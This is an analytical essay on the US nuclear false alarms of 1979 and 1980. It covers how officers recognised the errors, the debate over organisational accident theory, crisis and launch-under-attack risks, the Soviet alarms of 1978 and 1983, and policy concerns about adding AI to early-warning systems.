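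The record for June is mixed. NORAD had six days' notice of the fault from the false numbers of 28 May, but the same equipment was still sending out warnings on 3 June. SAC's duty officer sounded the klaxon again on 6 June, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false counts. But NORAD rejected the 6 June warning much sooner than the first, probably helped by the new open telephone line.

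Fighters took off in November but stayed on the ground in June, which the Archive takes as a sign that "something had been learned". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the false attack appeared on the screens of NORAD, which controlled the fighters, in November but not in June. The NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that the command's alert aircraft received no notice on 3 June and that no NORAD alarm levels appeared. NORAD would have had no reason to launch the fighters in June even if it had learned nothing from November. The President's command aircraft is better evidence, because the Pentagon's display did show false missiles in June and an officer there told the crew to wait on the runway. But the Pacific Command's aircraft took off, so not everyone had learned the lesson.

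The repairs are the best evidence that NORAD learned from the false alarms. By the end of 1980 it had dealt with the known causes of both sets of alarms and had started to look for other weaknesses. The appendix to Hart and Goldwater's report lists a study by Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, of weaknesses in how officers and the warning displays worked together. Sagan wanted people to examine this kind of problem. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not led to alerts. If he was right, the organisation had learned to prevent warning errors from putting forces on alert, though it could not eliminate the errors.

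### How far the record can test Sagan

None of these alarms led to an irreversible act, and Sagan's critics can fairly ask how many more harmless ones it would take to change his mind. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war*, by a safety engineer with almost 40 years' experience, makes the opposing case. It counts only a few false alarms and alerts in 50 years, none of which led to a loss, and attributes this mostly to very conservative engineering. That explanation fits the separation between warning computers and weapons, but it fits the 427M poorly, since NORAD was testing unfinished software on that computer while using it to watch for missiles.

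In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the military had done its job less successfully than people thought but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". He thought there were limits to how safe any organisation could be, not that these organisations were incompetent.

The harder objection is that his theory seems to gain support whether or not an accident happens. An accident would confirm it, and a near miss counts as an accident that almost happened. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* finds the same difficulty in Perrow's work, because no record without accidents, however long, rules out a later one.

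Perrow did not say how often to expect accidents. He said that "normal" was "not a statement of frequency", so twenty years without a catastrophe cannot count against his theory. If he had predicted a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting from 1960 to 1980 without one would have been only 12 per cent, and a clean record would be strong evidence against the theory. If he had predicted a 1 per cent chance, a clean record would have been the likely result, at about 82 per cent, and would prove very little. The safe years also give little support to the optimists, who expect errors too but expect officers to catch them.

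Sagan's narrower claims are easier to test, and they hold up fairly well. The line check shows that a safeguard can cause an alarm. The public account of the chip failure left out important design faults that Brown reported privately. Officials repeatedly cited the end of one alarm as a reason for confidence shortly before the next. His claim about learning is only half right, since NORAD repaired each fault it found but was slow to look for similar ones.

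None of this establishes that an accident was inevitable. GAO thought that failures like those of November and June were preventable, but that alerts that began with real objects were not, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". An alarm that better procedures would have prevented is weak evidence of an inherent limit, unless organisations keep failing to adopt such procedures for some reason. Sagan thought they do, because they have other goals, limited money and an interest in avoiding blame. The refusal to pay for a test computer before 1979 supports him, although the money came quickly afterwards, which supports his critics.

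Some safety engineers think both schools have framed the problem badly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argued that the high-reliability researchers' conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Carroll and his co-authors complained that the two schools had talked past each other, partly because neither had properly separated reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does its specified job consistently, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. The Thule radar was working reliably when it reported the Moon as a missile attack. The multiplexer of June 1980 was unreliable, but its errors could not launch a weapon. Sagan's long list of failures is therefore better evidence that the system was unreliable than that it was close to starting a war, and the officers' consistent performance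 does not prove that it was safe.

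## What stopped each alarm

Officers rejected all of these false alarms, but how much credit they deserve depends on how hard the errors were to recognise. Their success is a good reason to trust human judgment if they had to weigh conflicting evidence, but almost anyone would have rejected an alarm if the screens made no sense and no sensor had detected an attack. Brown gave the officers a great deal of credit. In November 1979, Odom prepared a cover note to Carter that summed up Brown's view by calling the system "vindicated".

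| | 5 October 1960 | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed | Objects in the radar's beams, at the highest alarm level | About 1,400 missiles | 2, 200 and then 2,020 at SAC; 200 and then 220 at the NMCC | 2,000 at SAC, 6 at the NMCC, 2,020 at the ANMCC |
| Evidence against it | No predicted impacts | Silent satellites and radars; wrong time of day | Silent sensors; erratic counts that differed between posts | The same, and a similar error three days before |
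| Who noticed | Staff at NORAD and SAC | Officers at SAC and the NMCC, then at NORAD | Officers at all the command posts | Officers at all the command posts |
| Time until first doubts | Unknown | About 1 minute | 2 to 3 minutes | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Time until NORAD's formal rejection | Unknown | 6 to 8 minutes | 29 minutes | 3½ minutes |
| What continued after the doubts | Nothing on record | Fighters and the President's command aircraft took off | The call went up a level; the Pacific command aircraft took off | SAC's crews stayed in their aircraft |

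In the three later alarms, officers doubted the display within about three minutes, but the reaction took longer to stop. On 3 June, NORAD took almost half an hour to reject the warning formally, and some precautions continued even after that. In November 1979, the fighters probably took off after the first doubts, because the pilots would have needed more than a minute to get airborne.

### How officers recognised the errors

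Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for rejecting the June data. The sensors had detected no missiles, the display did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving significantly different numbers.

The officers could check the sensors because direct lines bypassed NORAD's computers. The other two clues were partly luck, because they depended on how the chip failed. A fault that sent the same steady count to every post would have removed both. Officers needed some training to know what a real attack should look like, but not to doubt a report that 220 missiles had landed when no one had noticed any impacts. They also had to telephone each other to discover that their screens didn't match.

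These clues were not equally strong. A standard way to combine them is to start with the odds of a real attack and adjust them for each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence in a real attack ÷ chance of it in a false alarm)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers who see only a missile count put the odds of a real attack at 1 to 100. Suppose also that in a real attack, a breakdown would blank the direct sensor displays one time in 1,000, and the counts would be erratic and differ between posts one time in 100, while in a false alarm like those of June, both would always happen.

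| Evidence available | Odds of attack, June 1980 | Odds of attack, November 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile count only | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 |
| Count and its pattern | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Count, pattern and silent sensors | 1 to 10 million | 1 to 100,000 |

The pattern of the numbers would have helped officers in June even if they could not have checked the sensors. It was almost no help in November because the recording imitated a coherent attack.

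In November 1979, the screens at all four command posts showed the output of one computer system, so together they were no better evidence of an attack than a single screen. Wright points out that the attack appeared at all four posts, which made a local fault seem unlikely and so helped to hide the error. In June 1980, disagreement between the posts helped to expose the error. To check the November warning, the officers had to go back to the sensors, and Forden describes them reviewing the satellites' raw data and checking with radars around the country. The mismatch with the time of day, which USENIX mentions, was a useful extra clue, but an officer could have attributed it to a faulty clock.

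Brown praised human judgment, but he also credited the direct lines in his November report, telling Carter that the redundant warning paths had "provided the basis for correct decisions". Officers still had to look at the other displays and believe them. This did not take exceptional skill, since SAC later made comparing the displays a routine instruction for its duty officers.

The faults of November and June both arose inside NORAD, which the direct lines bypassed. This was only partly luck, because NORAD did much of the processing and so had many opportunities for error. The test data of 6 March 1980 came from a satellite's own ground station, so the direct lines that had exposed the November error could have carried the false data to SAC and the NMCC. The direct satellite display might then have repeated the error, though radar could still have contradicted it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff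 attributed the quick recognition of the March mistake to the precautions for the test, including an open telephone line.

In 1960, before there were warning satellites, the evidence against the Moon alarm came from the same radar system that had raised it. The system had predicted no impacts. Officers had to conclude that this meant there were no missiles, and not that a radar only a few days into operation had failed to calculate where they would land. This probably took more judgment than recognising the June 1980 errors, though there is very little record of how the officers decided.

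Judgment also mattered more in the alert of 3 October 1979. The false report came from a radar, so a direct line to the sensor could not have shown whether the attack was real. The Pentagon duty officer decided against a wider call, which Odom thought the rules required. That decision is better evidence of skilled judgment than the officers' response to either of the computer failures for which officials praised them.

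### Why the reactions continued

Officials also praised the officers for following the rules. The Defense Department fact sheet of 4 June 1980 concluded that staff had performed well and "in accordance with established directives". In March, the Joint Chiefs had reported approvingly that NORAD's staff followed their checklists exactly after a simulated target appeared, even though this meant convening a conference about a radar that was not yet in service.

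Hart and Goldwater thought checklists would be very useful in a real attack, because officers under extreme pressure would need procedures worked out in advance. But they did not say how officers should balance the checklist against "sound judgment".

Podvig wrote *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* in response to proposals to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions as AI spreads. He concluded that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He argued that the officers could see that the sensors had detected no attack, but still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. Their checklists had no option for a display they did not trust, and they apparently did not feel able to create that option. He thought they should not have convened a missile display conference on either 3 or 6 June.

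This claim is too strong as a description of what the officers believed, since every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. He also criticises the missile display conferences too harshly. Duty officers routinely used these calls to compare evidence, and comparing their screens was one way they could recognise the June errors. His criticism is more convincing when applied to what the officers did with their forces.

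SAC's controller had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of attack, and Brown defended this rule as necessary for the bombers' survival. His defence is good for 3 June, when the controller had little time and the fault was new to most of the people involved. It is weaker for 6 June, when Podvig would have hoped that somebody would think before sounding the klaxon again. SAC normally left its crews in their barracks, and another large number on a display with a known fault gave little reason to think that afternoon was more dangerous than any other.

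The controller could also check the sensors' direct display or use the telephone line that the command centers had kept open since 3 June. A Defense Department summary that Brzezinski sent to Carter after the first alarm said this line would allow "even more prompt override" of false indications. On 6 June NORAD's formal rejection came a minute and a half after the klaxon. Waiting for it would have used up some of the bombers' few minutes of escape time, but checking the direct display would have taken only seconds.

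SAC ended its alert about 13 minutes after NORAD formally rejected the warning, a delay Podvig found hard to justify. One possible reason is that false numbers kept appearing until about three minutes before SAC stood down, according to the times in *3/6 June False Indications*. Until they stopped, SAC could not have relied on the BMEWS data that came through NORAD. The satellites would still have given warning, and the crews had already turned off their engines. Keeping the crews in their seats for a few more minutes was a precaution that took little effort while one source of warning was unusable. But no surviving document gives this as SAC's reason, and the controller may simply have waited for the screen to clear.

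On 3 June, the Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference when all the command posts were already convinced that the data were false, so the need to protect the forces explains this decision much less well. Podvig used the episode to argue that a checklist too easily prevails over judgment. But if Hart and Goldwater described the rules correctly, the officer could have asked for a formal assessment and ended the call without raising it to a threat assessment conference, as happened three days later. Raising it may therefore have been poor judgment rather than obedience to a checklist, unless a more detailed rule required it.

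The higher conference led the Pacific Command to launch its command aircraft. If the Pentagon officer only wanted to assure everyone that there was no attack, calling that conference was a bad way to do it, because the call was also a signal to start protecting forces. After 6 June the Joint Chiefs redefined the conferences in their emergency procedures, according to the NORAD talking paper.

On 3 June, one officer interrupted a procedure by telling the crew of the President's command aircraft not to take off. This is evidence against Podvig's broadest claim, because a person stopped a response that the rules had triggered. But the fact sheet links the order to the disappearance of the missiles from the Pentagon's screens. If the officer was waiting for the screens to clear, even though the sensors had detected no missiles at any point, the order supports Podvig's point that officers gave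 the display too much weight.

### The assumption behind the rules

Podvig also argued that procedures depend on what the people writing them expect. If those people assume that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, they will write checklists based on that assumption, which will also affect the officers' supposedly independent judgment. His example was the senators' worry that a real attack might follow a burst of false data. An officer who has learned to expect this cannot relax when the data prove false, because the error might be part of the attack.

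He contrasted the American officers with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 apparently dismissed a warning of five missiles because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. Podvig cautioned that the real story was more complicated. The same reasoning might have applied to SAC's first display on 3 June, which showed only two missiles.

Relying on common sense about how wars begin would have been risky at Strategic Air Command (SAC). Two missiles from a submarine could have been the start of an attack on headquarters and bomber bases, and more could have followed before the crews reached their aircraft. The instruction to alert the crews protected the bombers in case an officer's common sense was wrong. Checking the direct sensor data was a safer use of judgment because it did not depend on guessing how the Soviet Union would attack. SAC's checklist later required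 this check, and such a requirement can help officers' judgment by directing them to the relevant data.

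## Whether the checks would hold under worse conditions

The officers of 1979 and 1980 worked under fairly good conditions. Nobody in Washington expected a war at the time, the direct lines from the satellites were working, and no President was waiting to hear whether to fire missiles. Their success is good evidence of how similar officers would handle another error on a quiet day, but weaker evidence of how they would handle one in a crisis, when a warning would be easier to believe and the pressure to act on it greater.

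One earlier false alarm came during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when NORAD went on alert over a supposed missile bound for Florida. It is to the officers' credit that nothing worse followed, but the report concerned a single missile, and they could wait a few minutes to find out whether it was real. Waiting would have been much harder if the screens had shown 1,400 missiles.

### How a crisis changes the odds

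How far officers should believe a display depends partly on how likely an attack was before it appeared. Suppose that false displays appear three times a year, close to NORAD's own guess, and that in ordinary times a real attack comes at a rate of 0.001 a year. The second figure is invented, as are the others in this example. The odds that a display is real are then

0.001 : 3 = 1 : 3,000

Now suppose that in a severe crisis the attack rate rises to 0.5 a year. That sounds high, but over a two-week crisis it means a chance of only about 2 per cent. The odds become

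0.5 : 3 = 1 : 6

The display is still probably false. The chance of a nuclear attack is one in seven, far below the 90 per cent certainty a President might want before firing. But officers would find that chance much harder to dismiss than one in 3,000.

If they then check sensors whose data bypass the faulty equipment and see no sign of an attack, the odds of a real attack fall again. If those sensors would miss a real attack one time in 100, the odds drop back to 1 to 600, which reverses most of the effect of the crisis.

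Checking an alarm against other sensors works only if the sensors are independent. If they shared a relay station, as SAC's lines to NORAD did in 1961, and an enemy would disable it in half of all real attacks, silence from the sensors would be much less reassuring.

| Evidence | Odds of attack, ordinary times | Odds of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Display alone | 1 to 3,000 | 1 to 6 |
| Display, with independent sensors silent | 1 to 300,000 | 1 to 600 |
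| Display, with sensors silent that share a weak point | about 1 to 6,000 | about 1 to 12 |

Officers who did not know about the relay station would think an attack 50 times less likely than it was.

A shared fault can also make a false alarm look confirmed. Suppose a second sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly shows missiles in only one false alarm in 1,000. If it shows missiles when the display does during a crisis, the odds rise to 165 to 1 in favour of an attack. But if a common fault makes both show missiles in half of all false alarms, the true odds are only about 1 to 3.

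In an early study of firing missiles on warning, analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas thought the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor was "infinitesimal" (National Security Archive, 2019). They may have been right about the sensors, but the false alarm of November 1979 happened without any sensor malfunctioning.

NORAD's rules for a crisis may have made matters worse. In the *Appendix and Supplement* to a study of mistaken nuclear war, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote Bruce Blair, the former missile launch officer, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Strategic intelligence here means information suggesting that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. According to Blair, positive signs from any two of the three were enough for high confidence. Such intelligence during a tense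 week, together with one false sensor reading, could therefore have produced a high-confidence warning, although in the invented example that combination gives odds of only 1 to 6.

The rule had some logic, since an attack is more likely in a crisis. But tension between governments does not help determine whether a particular display shows a real attack.

Blair also wrote that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. If the events of 9 November 1979 had happened during a crisis, officers might have counted the apparent break in a satellite circuit and the false missiles that followed as two separate signs of an attack. They could still have corrected the mistake using the direct lines, if those lines had kept working.

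### Attempts to calculate the danger

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) had already criticised an earlier model by two of the three. That model treated every conference called to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed that retaliation followed automatically if officers took too long to resolve the alarm. Marsh was right to object, because a President who is still unsure can decide not to fire.

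Barrett and his co-authors gave leaders that choice in their main paper, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). Their average estimate was a 2 per cent chance each year that the United States or Russia would launch by mistake, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Their assumptions imply an average of only 14 hours of crisis a year, but crises accounted for about half of the risk, so an hour of crisis in their model is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

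These results depend heavily on a guess about how likely a leader would be to launch after receiving a mistaken top-level warning in a crisis. No example of this was available, so the model treats every probability from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely. The American alarms cannot narrow that range because none reached the President. The model is more useful for showing that crises matter than for estimating how likely a mistaken war is.

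### Launch under attack

A leader who could wait for explosions would have little reason to act on a doubtful display, but launch under attack requires a decision before the warheads land. American planners added this option for Minuteman missiles to the nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979, less than six weeks before the test tape's data appeared on NORAD's screens. Odom wanted the option removed, arguing that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. A 1978 Pentagon study had concluded that a President could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but should not have to decide that quickly.

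Harold Brown supported the option of launching after a warning because it might deter an attack. Soviet planners would have less reason to strike American silos if the missiles might be gone before their own arrived. President Ronald Reagan later approved a directive that took a similar position. The United States would not rely irrevocably on launching after a warning, but it would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what it would do. This argument is reasonable, since uncertainty can deter an enemy even if no President would ever use the option.

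*Launch Under Attack*, an article in War on the Rocks, objects that the United States would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so the option to launch under attack makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. This is convincing if the country can still retaliate after it has been hit. But General Joseph Ralston, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the communications for ordering a launch would be much less reliable after a first strike, which would put pressure on a President to give the order early even if many weapons would survive.

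Blair became the best-known critic of this pressure. Blair (2007), in *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status*, called the process "going to war by checklist" and thought that its deadlines left almost no room for careful deliberation. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out how a decision might go after a Russian launch:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
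|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are |
| 4 to 9 | Staff notify the President and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | A general briefs the President on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 17 | The President chooses a response |
| 18 to 22 | The order goes out and crews carry it out |
| 22 to 27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
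| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The President hears the options before the radars can confirm what the satellites reported. Dual phenomenology still works on this timetable, but the radar evidence arrives while the President is already deciding.

The false alarm of November 1979 fits these limits better than the one of 3 June 1980. If the false display in November had appeared at minute one, NORAD would have dismissed it between minutes seven and nine, around the time of the briefing. In June, NORAD took 29 minutes to formally reject the alarm, and real warheads would have been exploding by then. The comparison is a little unfair, since officers doubted the June display within three minutes and had no deadline for formally rejecting it. With a strict deadline, they might have done so sooner.

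Deadlines can also make people careless. Blair wrote that the crews in the two major American false alarms took eight minutes to answer instead of three, and were dismissed for it. The main official accounts mention no dismissals, and eight minutes does not match either day in June 1980. If the story is true of November 1979, later crews had a strong reason to answer quickly even when they needed longer.

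Submarine attacks leave the least time. The 2013 model assumes that officers resolve alarms at a steady rate, so that the chance of an alarm lasting longer than the time available is

*e*^(−*w*/*y*)

where *w* is the decision time and *y* is the average time that officers need. Take *y* as 3.5 minutes, the model's most likely value. With about 15 minutes to decide, its central figure for an ICBM attack that both satellites and radar have reported, roughly 1 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved. With 3.25 minutes, its figure for a submarine attack reported by only one kind of sensor, about 40 per cent would be. If leaders insisted on both kinds of sensor for a submarine attack, the model leaves them no time at all.

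A Pentagon study in 1981 found much the same problem. In one scenario, the first submarine-launched missiles would hit the command system 3.5 minutes after leaving the water, too soon for anyone to assess the warning and send an order. The Reagan administration responded by trying to improve the command system. Better communications could make it possible to retaliate against a real attack, but they would also make it easier to carry out a mistaken order in time.

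The American government rejected Blair's account. In October 2007 Christina Rocca, its representative at the Conference on Disarmament, said that American nuclear forces had never been on "hair-trigger alert", that their posture gave the President "maximum decision time and flexibility", and that many safeguards protected against an accidental launch. Four days later Blair published a rebuttal, calling her first two claims wrong and the third misleading.

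Part of this dispute is about words. The posture does not force anyone to fire, because a President can wait and American submarines at sea could retaliate later. But "maximum decision time" is a generous term for the window Blair gave, about 12 minutes. A President who waited longer might lose many of the land-based missiles and perhaps the means of giving orders. Blair also conceded that a mistaken launch is less likely when relations are good, because leaders are then more inclined to doubt a warning. He expected the risk to rise sharply in a confrontation.

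### Alerts that alarm the other side

Brown defended the early alert of SAC's bombers as a step that an officer could easily reverse. But in a crisis, Soviet leaders might have seen the alert as preparation for an attack. Brezhnev's protest had shown that they took even a peacetime alarm seriously.

Paul Nitze, a senior arms control negotiator, warned in 1970 that a policy of launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, worried that it could encourage one side to act too hastily. Each government could treat the other's precautions as evidence of an attack. If Soviet commanders had raised their readiness because American bombers were starting their engines, American intelligence would have reported the Soviet move. According to Blair's account of NORAD's rules, that report could have counted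 as one of the two signs needed for a high-confidence warning.

A simple invented model shows when such a cycle would settle down. Suppose that each side answers a rise in the other's readiness with a rise *k* times as large. An initial step of size 1 leads to a total increase of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 0.5, the total is 2. If it is 0.9, the total is 10. If each side matches or exceeds what the other has done, the increases continue until somebody deliberately stops them.

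The Soviet Union's peacetime caution might have made its crisis alerts look more threatening. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders expected to have time to ready their forces during a crisis. This caution made accidents less likely in peacetime, but moving warheads out of storage could have looked to an American analyst like preparation for a first strike.

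The Cuban missile crisis is some evidence that alerts can stay under control. American forces stayed on raised alert for 30 days and Soviet forces for almost as long, and neither side attacked. But it is only one case, and it came before warning satellites and the American launch-under-attack option.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

The best-known false alarm of the Cold War happened during a tense period, though not an open confrontation like that of 1962. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that several missiles were coming from the United States. In the usual story, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning from his superiors. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, repeats the claim that he did not pass it on.

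In Podvig's less dramatic account, the computer apparently sent the alarm up to the General Staff without waiting for Petrov, who then reported that he thought it was false. Podvig thinks other officers would probably have reached the same conclusion without him, and he found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm.

Podvig thinks that even if Soviet leaders had believed the warning, at that point they would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which would have made it possible to transmit a launch order but was not an order to fire. They would normally then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If he is right, this policy of waiting was a greater safeguard than one officer's judgment.

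Blair (2014) disagreed about the policy, writing that the Soviet Union had copied America's "accident-prone" practice of launching on warning. Podvig gives a more detailed account and attributes the difference to the Soviet Union's lack of radars far beyond its borders, which would have left it very little time to act on a warning. But he relied mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because hardly any Soviet documents on the subject are available.

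Petrov doubted the alarm because the operators could not see any missiles in the satellite's picture, the attack looked too small, and the system was new and known to be unreliable. He also thought a sudden American attack was unlikely despite the tension. Podvig writes that the belief that war would come only after a long crisis helped Soviet officers dismiss false alarms. During such a crisis, the same belief would have been a reason to take an alarm seriously.

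A Soviet false alarm in January 1978 closely resembled the American one of November 1979, because in both cases a simulated attack reached the people who would have had to respond to a real one. The commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The simulated attack from China set off an alarm at every higher command center, and officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact.

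### Warning software that operators cannot trace

In June 1980 the false displays showed only numbers, some of them absurd. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig asked readers to imagine that an apparently sophisticated AI program had instead produced an assessment of the whole situation. In 1980 SAC could telephone NORAD and learn that NORAD's sensors had detected nothing. With such a program, a call might not settle the question if neither SAC nor NORAD's officers knew how it had reached its conclusion.

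Podvig suspected that AI might differ from older technology only in degree, and thought that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it mattered more.

The American alarms partly support him. In 1979 and 1980 officers rejected the displays before anyone knew what had caused the false alarms, because they could compare the displays with data that had arrived by another route. An AI program that nobody can explain would be much more dangerous if its summary of all the sensor data replaced the separate displays than if officers could still view the sensor data separately.

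AI could also improve the warnings. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could help them process, verify and present information better. *Out of the Loop Again* suggests that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A program could have detected in November 1979 that the times in the simulated attack did not match the clock, or in June 1980 that the command posts were showing different numbers. Ordinary software could also have made these checks if someone had thought to include them.

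Officers would be right to trust a more accurate system more, but they would find its rare mistakes much harder to reject. Suppose, in the earlier example, that AI reduces false displays from three a year to one in 100 years. The odds that a display is real would rise to 1 to 10 in ordinary times and 50 to 1 in a crisis. If sensors that miss one attack in 100 detected nothing, the crisis odds would fall only to 1 to 2. The total danger could still be far lower, because there would be 300 times fewer false displays. It would rise only if leaders became more than 300 times as likely to act on each one.

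Such a low error rate would be hard to verify because engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack. They would have to train and test a program on missile tests, space launches and simulations. If they used the same simulations for the satellite and radar programs, both might misclassify an unfamiliar event in the same way, so their warnings would no longer be independent even though the sensors rely on different physics.

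Governments' promises so far have mostly been about the decision to use nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes an agreement between the United States and China that AI should never make that decision, and calls it only a starting point. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, a senior American defense official told The Washington Post in February 2026 that it was still policy to keep "a human in the loop".

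Promises that people will make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons are worth having, but people already controlled every step towards a launch in the American system of 1980. Strategic Air Command crews still ran to their bombers because of a faulty chip. A rule about the final decision does not determine what information the President receives, how long officers have to check it, or which forces move in the meantime.

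Recent policy research raises similar concerns. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that governments have no shared definition of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (September 2026) warns that countries are bringing AI into nuclear systems before they have adequate safeguards, and calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new fail-safe review.

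Drawing on the old alarms, members of such a review could check whether a simulation can reach a live display, whether officers can see the sensor data without the program's interpretation, and whether the people sending a warning can see what the recipients see. These problems do not depend on how the software works.

However, the June alarms are a poor guide to how AI might fail. The bad chip sent different numbers to different posts, which exposed the error. An AI program could send everyone the same detailed and plausible account, which would look more like the test tape of November 1979. It might also recommend a response, which the old warning computers never did. Finding the cause would be harder too, because a mistake in a program that has learned from examples may have no single faulty part. Engineers could replace the chip and the board around it, but retraining a program to remove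 one error could introduce another.
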